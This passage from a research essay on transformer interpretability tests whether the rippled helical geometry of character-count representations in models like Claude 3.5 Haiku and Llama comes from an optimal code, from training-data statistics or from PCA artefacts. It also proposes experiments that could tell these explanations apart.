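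Networks can also form ordered geometry when their inputs have no correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction in which one US city lies from another, such as north-west. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than others. The network still learned a map, from which a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Removing the activation directions that encode the map cut accuracy from 98% to 22%, while keeping only those directions left it at 93%. Prieto and colleagues call such features value-coding, because the network's calculation requires the value itself. A character count looks much more like a value-coding feature than like the name of a month.

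The exponential formula also fits the measured count curves poorly. Even if similarity falls very slowly over the range, the formula gives the first three components only about 83% of the variance and the first six about 91%. In Haiku, six components hold 95%, and in most of the open models three hold more than 93%. The measured curves are smoother than an exponential similarity allows. A smoother similarity function could match them, but there are no word statistics for character counts from which to derive one.

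## Testing the explanations against measured transformer geometry

We would expect a rippled curve whether the shape is an optimal compromise, comes from the training data or is a product of the analysis. The three explanations differ mainly in what should happen when conditions change:

| | Optimal compromise | Training data | Product of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | More when the task needs precision, fewer when space is scarce | Depends on how fast similarity falls in the data | Any slowly drifting curve fits into a few |
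| Range | More values need more dimensions | More values need more dimensions if the data separate them equally well | No effect for a random walk |
| Noise | Wider bands, fewer folds | No effect unless the data change | Blurs the averages |
| Training time | The curve sharpens as the model learns the task | The curve appears once the model has learned the statistics | Smooth components at any stage |
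| Similarity | Falls, turns negative, becomes positive again | Follows the data, and rings only if dimensions are missing | Can turn negative when the mean is subtracted |

Researchers have rarely changed one of these conditions while holding the others fixed, so most of the available evidence is indirect.

### What PCA does to a random walk

When similarity falls exponentially but very slowly, the first six principal components hold about 91% of the variance, the same as for a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) explain why in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. To interpret PCA plots of a network's weights during training, they calculated what such a plot would look like if the weights moved at random.

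A random walk adds a new random vector to its position at every step. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, these vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. The squared distance between two positions is then proportional to the number of steps between them, so the walk is approximately a Wiener helix.

After subtracting the mean, the walk's similarity matrix is essentially the inverse of a simple matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side of it. Multiplying the wave cos(πkt/n) by this simple matrix only rescales it, by 2 − 2cos(πk/n), which is about (πk/n)² for slow waves. The wave is therefore also an eigenvector of the similarity matrix, with an eigenvalue of about (n/πk)². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the share of variance in the kth component is

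6/(π²k²).

When PCA is applied to a high-dimensional random walk, the projection onto the first component is half a cycle of a cosine and accounts for 61% of the variance, while the projection onto the second is a full cycle and accounts for 15%. The first three components together account for 83%, and the first six for 91%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and plots of one component against another closely matched the predicted Lissajous curves.

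Haiku's six components hold 95%, which isn't much more. A slightly smoother walk makes up the difference. In a walk with momentum, each step keeps a fixed fraction of the previous step and adds a random vector to it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula for this case gives the following shares for 150 points, next to the measured values for character counts:

| | First three components | First six |
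|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 83% | 91% |
| Walk with momentum 0.7 | 87% | 95% |
| Walk with momentum 0.9 | 93% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | – | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 79% | 82% |

The variance figures show only that the average vectors change smoothly with the count. The figures for GPT-2's averages are lower than those for a plain random walk.

A good fit to a helix isn't much better as evidence. Sinii and Balagansky of T-Tech fitted a steady rotation to Llama's curve, with one turn per 155 characters and an R² of 0.98. The same fit to an ideal random walk of 150 steps gives about one turn per 185 characters, also with an R² of 0.98. Llama's curve turns somewhat faster, but since the random walk fits a steady rotation equally well, the steadiness isn't evidence of a counting mechanism.

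Fourier components explain almost as much of the variance in Haiku's count curve as the same number of principal components, with a gap of at most 10% according to Gurnee and colleagues. If the Fourier components are waves that complete whole cycles over the range, a random walk has a gap of 15 percentage points for two components and 8 for six. Haiku's gap is a little smaller than the random walk's for two components, but the test barely distinguishes between the explanations.

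### Waves from bumps

PCA can produce waves even when nothing in the data oscillates. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's (2023) finding that PCA returns oscillating components when signals are smooth or are shifted copies of one another. Neuroscientists often record both kinds of signal.

Suppose Haiku's ten count features are shifted copies of one bump-shaped profile, each centred on a different count. The similarity of two counts then depends mostly on the difference between them, so PCA returns waves even though each feature has only one bump. The waves and bumps are two descriptions of the same points, so we can't use PCA to determine which the model "really" uses.

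Dyer and Kording illustrate the general problem with three datasets that have identical principal components: a single round cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. Waves also appear in the principal components of physical systems that don't represent anything. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, shows that when a system on a regular grid has the same statistics everywhere, its principal components correspond to waves on the grid.

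This null case also overlaps uncomfortably with the explanation from training data. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyse a discrete Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk pulled towards the origin in proportion to its distance from it. Once the walk settles down, the similarity between two positions falls exponentially with the number of steps between them. Karkada and colleagues measured roughly the same exponential decline for dates in text, so PCA gives the same kind of curve for both. The curve's shape is therefore not enough to show that it comes from the text. That takes further evidence, such as the kinks at the world wars and their successful prediction of the curve from co-occurrence counts.

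### Ringing without projection

The PCA objection is weaker against ringing than against ripple, because you can calculate cosine similarities directly from the full vectors. Ringing in those similarities can't come from dropping components in the analysis. Subtracting the mean can still cause at least the negative values.

If we take 150 vectors at right angles to each other and subtract their mean, every pair has a cosine similarity of −1/149. A random walk shows a much larger effect. On a scale where the walk starts at 0 and ends at 1, the centred inner product of positions s and t is proportional to

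1/3 − max(s, t) + (s² + t²)/2.

The cosine similarity between the start of the walk and later points is 0.52 a quarter of the way along, −0.25 halfway, −0.61 at three quarters and −0.50 at the end. The fall below zero and slight rise resemble the first part of ringing, but the similarity can't become positive again, because for a fixed s the inner product between the points at s and t only falls as t moves away from s in either direction.

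This makes the second positive band the most informative part of Haiku's similarity matrices. Gurnee and colleagues don't say whether they subtracted the mean before comparing the average activation vectors. They probably did, because activation vectors usually share a large common component that would otherwise keep most similarities positive. Subtracting the mean makes some similarities negative even without ringing, so the negative values are weak evidence for it. The positive values further out are stronger evidence, because they require the curve to bend back in a way that a random walk doesn't.

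The decoder vectors of the ten dictionary features are useful for the same reason. They also ring, even though they are not averages over tokens with the same count. A dictionary usually has a bias term that absorbs the average activation, so these vectors may also be partly centred, but that would again mainly affect the negative values.

This distinction matters for the countdown study of Llama-3.1-70B. Dunefsky and colleagues subtracted the mean from the attention heads' vectors for target lengths and, separately, from those for current positions, then computed cosine similarities between the two sets. Their main finding, that each position best matches the corresponding length, doesn't depend on the sign of the other similarities. However, negative similarities would not be evidence of ringing.

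Replacing activations and observing the output also avoids the problem of PCA artefacts, since these can't change a model's predictions. The experiments of this kind on Haiku and Llama show that the count subspace affects the models' predictions, but not that its bends do.

### Sharpening from layer to layer

From layer 0 to layer 3, the similarity curves of Haiku's count probes become more sharply peaked and their side rings grow. The compromise explanation predicts this if the number of dimensions stays the same, whereas random drift gives no reason to expect it.

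However, the peak could also sharpen because the model's estimate of the count improves while its encoding of each estimate stays the same. Five attention heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. For the counts in the test text, the typical error falls from about 9 characters to 6. Errors in the estimate blur the average vectors, which shrinks fast waves the most. A wave with a period of 50 characters keeps about 54% of its height when the error is 9 characters and 77% when it is 6. A wave with a period of 150 barely changes, from 93% to 97%. A better estimate therefore strengthens fast waves in the measured curve even if the encoding is unchanged. Probes trained on the same noisy activations should show a similar effect.

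The number of dimensions may also change from layer to layer. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution and trained probes at every layer to identify which of nine values between 300 and 700 was the distribution's mean. Accuracy rose from 87% at the first layer to 99% at the last. The similarity matrix of the probe vectors spread over more dimensions with depth, except at the last layer. If Haiku's representation of the count did the same, the extra dimensions should weaken the rings, so a test needs to measure the number of dimensions at each layer as well as the height of the rings.

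Sarfati and colleagues also point out that probe vectors describe how a quantity can be read from activations, not where those activations lie. The layer-by-layer comparison in Haiku uses only probe vectors.

### A smaller range, but not always fewer dimensions

In Haiku's representation of the characters remaining, two components explain 92% of the variance for values below 40. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this low dimensionality to the smaller range, which is consistent with a proportional estimate. If 150 counts need six dimensions, 40 values at the same resolution need 6 × 40/150 = 1.6.

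But a short piece of any smooth curve is flatter than the whole. The earlier code with three equal harmonics needs all six dimensions for 150 counts. If we keep only 40 consecutive counts, two components hold about 99% of the variance, even though we haven't redesigned the code for the smaller range. A short piece would also be flatter if the curve came from the training data. To support the compromise explanation specifically, we would have to compare the characters-remaining curve with a 40-character piece of the count curve and find that Haiku had adapted the characters-remaining curve to its task.

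The way Haiku builds this curve is better evidence that resolution matters. Each boundary head's output lies almost on a line and changes quickly over only part of the range. One head varies most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20, another between 10 and 20, and a third between 5 and 15. Their outputs sum to a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced values, which no single head produces. PCA would not create even spacing from uneven outputs. Removing this two-dimensional subspace raises the loss mainly at newlines, so Haiku uses it.

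In open models, the number of values a quantity can take doesn't by itself predict how many dimensions the model uses to represent it. The quantities that Bassi and Tomar studied all have small ranges, but nine orders of magnitude need more components than eleven bracket depths. For the same 15 table rows, Qwen3-4B uses one component in its middle layers, while the Gemma models use three or four. These results don't refute the compromise explanation, because the tasks differ in many ways besides range.

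### Cleaning up the helix

If noise around the curve limits how well a model counts, removing the noise should improve its counting. Todd and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only to place its count vectors closer to an ideal helix, and its average line-breaking error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. They also trained a second version on the correct newlines, and its error fell to 4.6 characters.

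The share of variance that the ideal helix explains rose from 69% to 93% in the version trained on the helix, but only to 73% in the version trained on newlines, even though the second version became better at breaking lines than the first. Training for accurate line breaking therefore did little to bring this curve closer to the ideal helix.

Todd and colleagues then copied just the three helix coordinates from each fine-tuned model into the original one, token by token. The error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 in both cases. They got a similar result for questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Training on the geometry raised accuracy from 36% to 73%, but copying the improved coordinates raised it only to 37%. For line breaking, copying activations in another low-dimensional subspace, or from later layers, recovered much of the improvement.

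This result doesn't fit well with a simple version of the compromise explanation, in which a cleaner curve gives later layers a more accurate count and so improves line breaks. Either these three directions contain only part of the count that Llama uses, or noise in them didn't limit its performance. The result is weaker evidence about Haiku, whose count curve occupies more dimensions.

### When the curve forms

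A network that needs the curve should form it as it learns the task. Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines in synthetic fixed-width text. An ordered curve of character counts emerged as the model abruptly improved. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training, but it increasingly raised the loss and suppressed newline predictions as the curve approached its final shape.

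This ties the curve to the task much more closely than PCA of a finished model can. It also fits the view that the network computes a character count, rather than first learning it as a pattern in words and later using it.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Before the curve exists, the model can't break lines and the directions that PCA finds have little to do with counting, so removing those directions is bound to have little effect. Abrupt improvement is also common when transformers learn algorithmic tasks. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found that small transformers often develop a partial solution during the plateau before the improvement, while their outputs are still repetitive. So an abrupt change would be unsurprising whether the final code was a rippled curve, a straight line or something else.

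Chaudhari also looked at the weights and found signs that the transition is an escape from a saddle point, where the loss is nearly flat but curves downwards in some direction. The attention weights changed in only a few directions, a downward-curving direction appeared briefly in the loss, and starting from smaller random weights delayed the transition. Such an escape explains why learning speeds up suddenly, but the amount of bending must depend on something else. Varying the noise or the number of dimensions in the same small model could show what it depends on.

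### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared moving an activation vector along the curve with moving it straight across. If the bends were only an artefact, the choice of path wouldn't matter. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages in 64 dimensions. They also fitted a curve to the model's normal output probabilities.

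Then they replaced the activation with 50 successive points on a path from one answer to another. When the path followed the curve, probability moved smoothly through the answers in between, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When the path was straight, probability often jumped between answers that weren't neighbours, and near the middle of the path, unrelated words sometimes received more probability than any single answer. The table gives the average distance of the outputs from the model's normal output curve, along with the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve:

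| | Output distance, curved path | Output distance, straight path | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a smooth sequence of outputs. The resulting paths resembled the fitted curve more than a straight line. For weekdays, months and letters, R² was 0.75 to 0.78 for the curve and 0.23 to 0.42 for the line. The match to the curve was weaker for ages (0.47, against 0.24 for the line).

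Sarfati and colleagues found the same problem with straight paths. They moved Llama's activations in a straight line from those for a distribution with a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. When the model's predictions centred on 500, they were much too spread out. Following the curve kept the spread closer to the correct value.

These experiments rule out that the curves are purely a product of PCA. They don't favour a particular origin, because later layers learn from activations near the curve and may respond strangely to any others. Even a random walk would pass the test, because its midpoint is far from the straight line between its ends, at a distance of half that line's length. A straight path would therefore take the activations to equally unfamiliar places.

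Two other results from Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that data can shape a curve in unhelpful ways. They trained a small video model on a car moving through a valley between a wall and a goal. The car's positions form a line with two ends, but the model's curve is closed, which they attribute to both ends looking distinctive. A code designed to avoid large errors would keep those ends apart. They also gave a language model sequences generated by random walks on a grid of words. The walks visited the middle of the grid more often than its edges, and the activations formed a dome instead of a flat grid.

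For character counts, the equivalent experiment would move the count vector in Haiku or Llama from 20 to 80, once along the curve and once in a straight line. If the model, with the vector halfway along the straight path, breaks lines as it would at a count of about 50, its line breaking doesn't depend on the curve's bends.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A small transformer like Chaudhari's takes little compute to train, so researchers could train many and vary the conditions in the opening table independently. The most direct experiment would use one ordering in the training text and a different one in the task. Suppose 100 invented words stand for 100 values. Words that are close in the first ordering occur near each other in the text, but the model must answer questions that depend on a second, shuffled ordering. The curve should follow the first ordering if the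 data determine the geometry, and the second if usefulness does. Both could happen in the same model, with the embeddings following the text and later layers following the task. A random walk gives no reason to expect either ordering.

We could test the explanations by training models with different amounts of Gaussian noise added to the residual stream between the layers that write the count and those that read it. We would switch the noise off when measuring the curve so that it doesn't blur the averages. The compromise explanation predicts that models trained with little noise will use longer curves with closer folds, while models trained with a lot will use curves closer to an arc. In the earlier four-dimensional example, a plain circle became better than the winding curve at a noise level of about 0.17. Co-occurrence statistics don't change with this noise, so the explanation from training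 data predicts the same curve at every noise level.

To vary range and precision separately, we could wrap the text at 40, 80 or 160 characters and change how close a newline has to be to count as correct. Both the compromise and the data explanations predict that longer lines will need more dimensions. Only the compromise explanation predicts fewer dimensions when errors of up to 20 characters carry no penalty. The text should stay the same when the scoring changes.

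Limiting the count to a bottleneck of 3, 5, 11 or 19 dimensions would test the mathematics of ringing. For a band like the triangular one used earlier, low-rank approximation predicts that the rings will almost disappear by 19 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues' particle simulation suggests instead that ringing will increase with the number of dimensions. This experiment wouldn't show where the band came from, since it would ring in the same way whether or not it came from the training data.

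Each experiment also needs two controls. The first repeats the analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture, because attention averages over earlier tokens even with random weights and may already make activations drift smoothly. The second is a random walk as smooth as the measured curve. Ripples that appear equally in both controls need no further explanation.

We could train a model from scratch with a penalty for bending the count curve, keeping the noise and the vectors' maximum length fixed. If the bends are useful, the model should break lines less accurately than one trained without the penalty, and the gap should widen as lines get longer. Todd and colleagues ran a similar experiment by training Llama towards a straight line, which reduced the error almost as much as training it towards a helix. But Llama had already learned to count with a curve, and its later layers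 had adapted to it.
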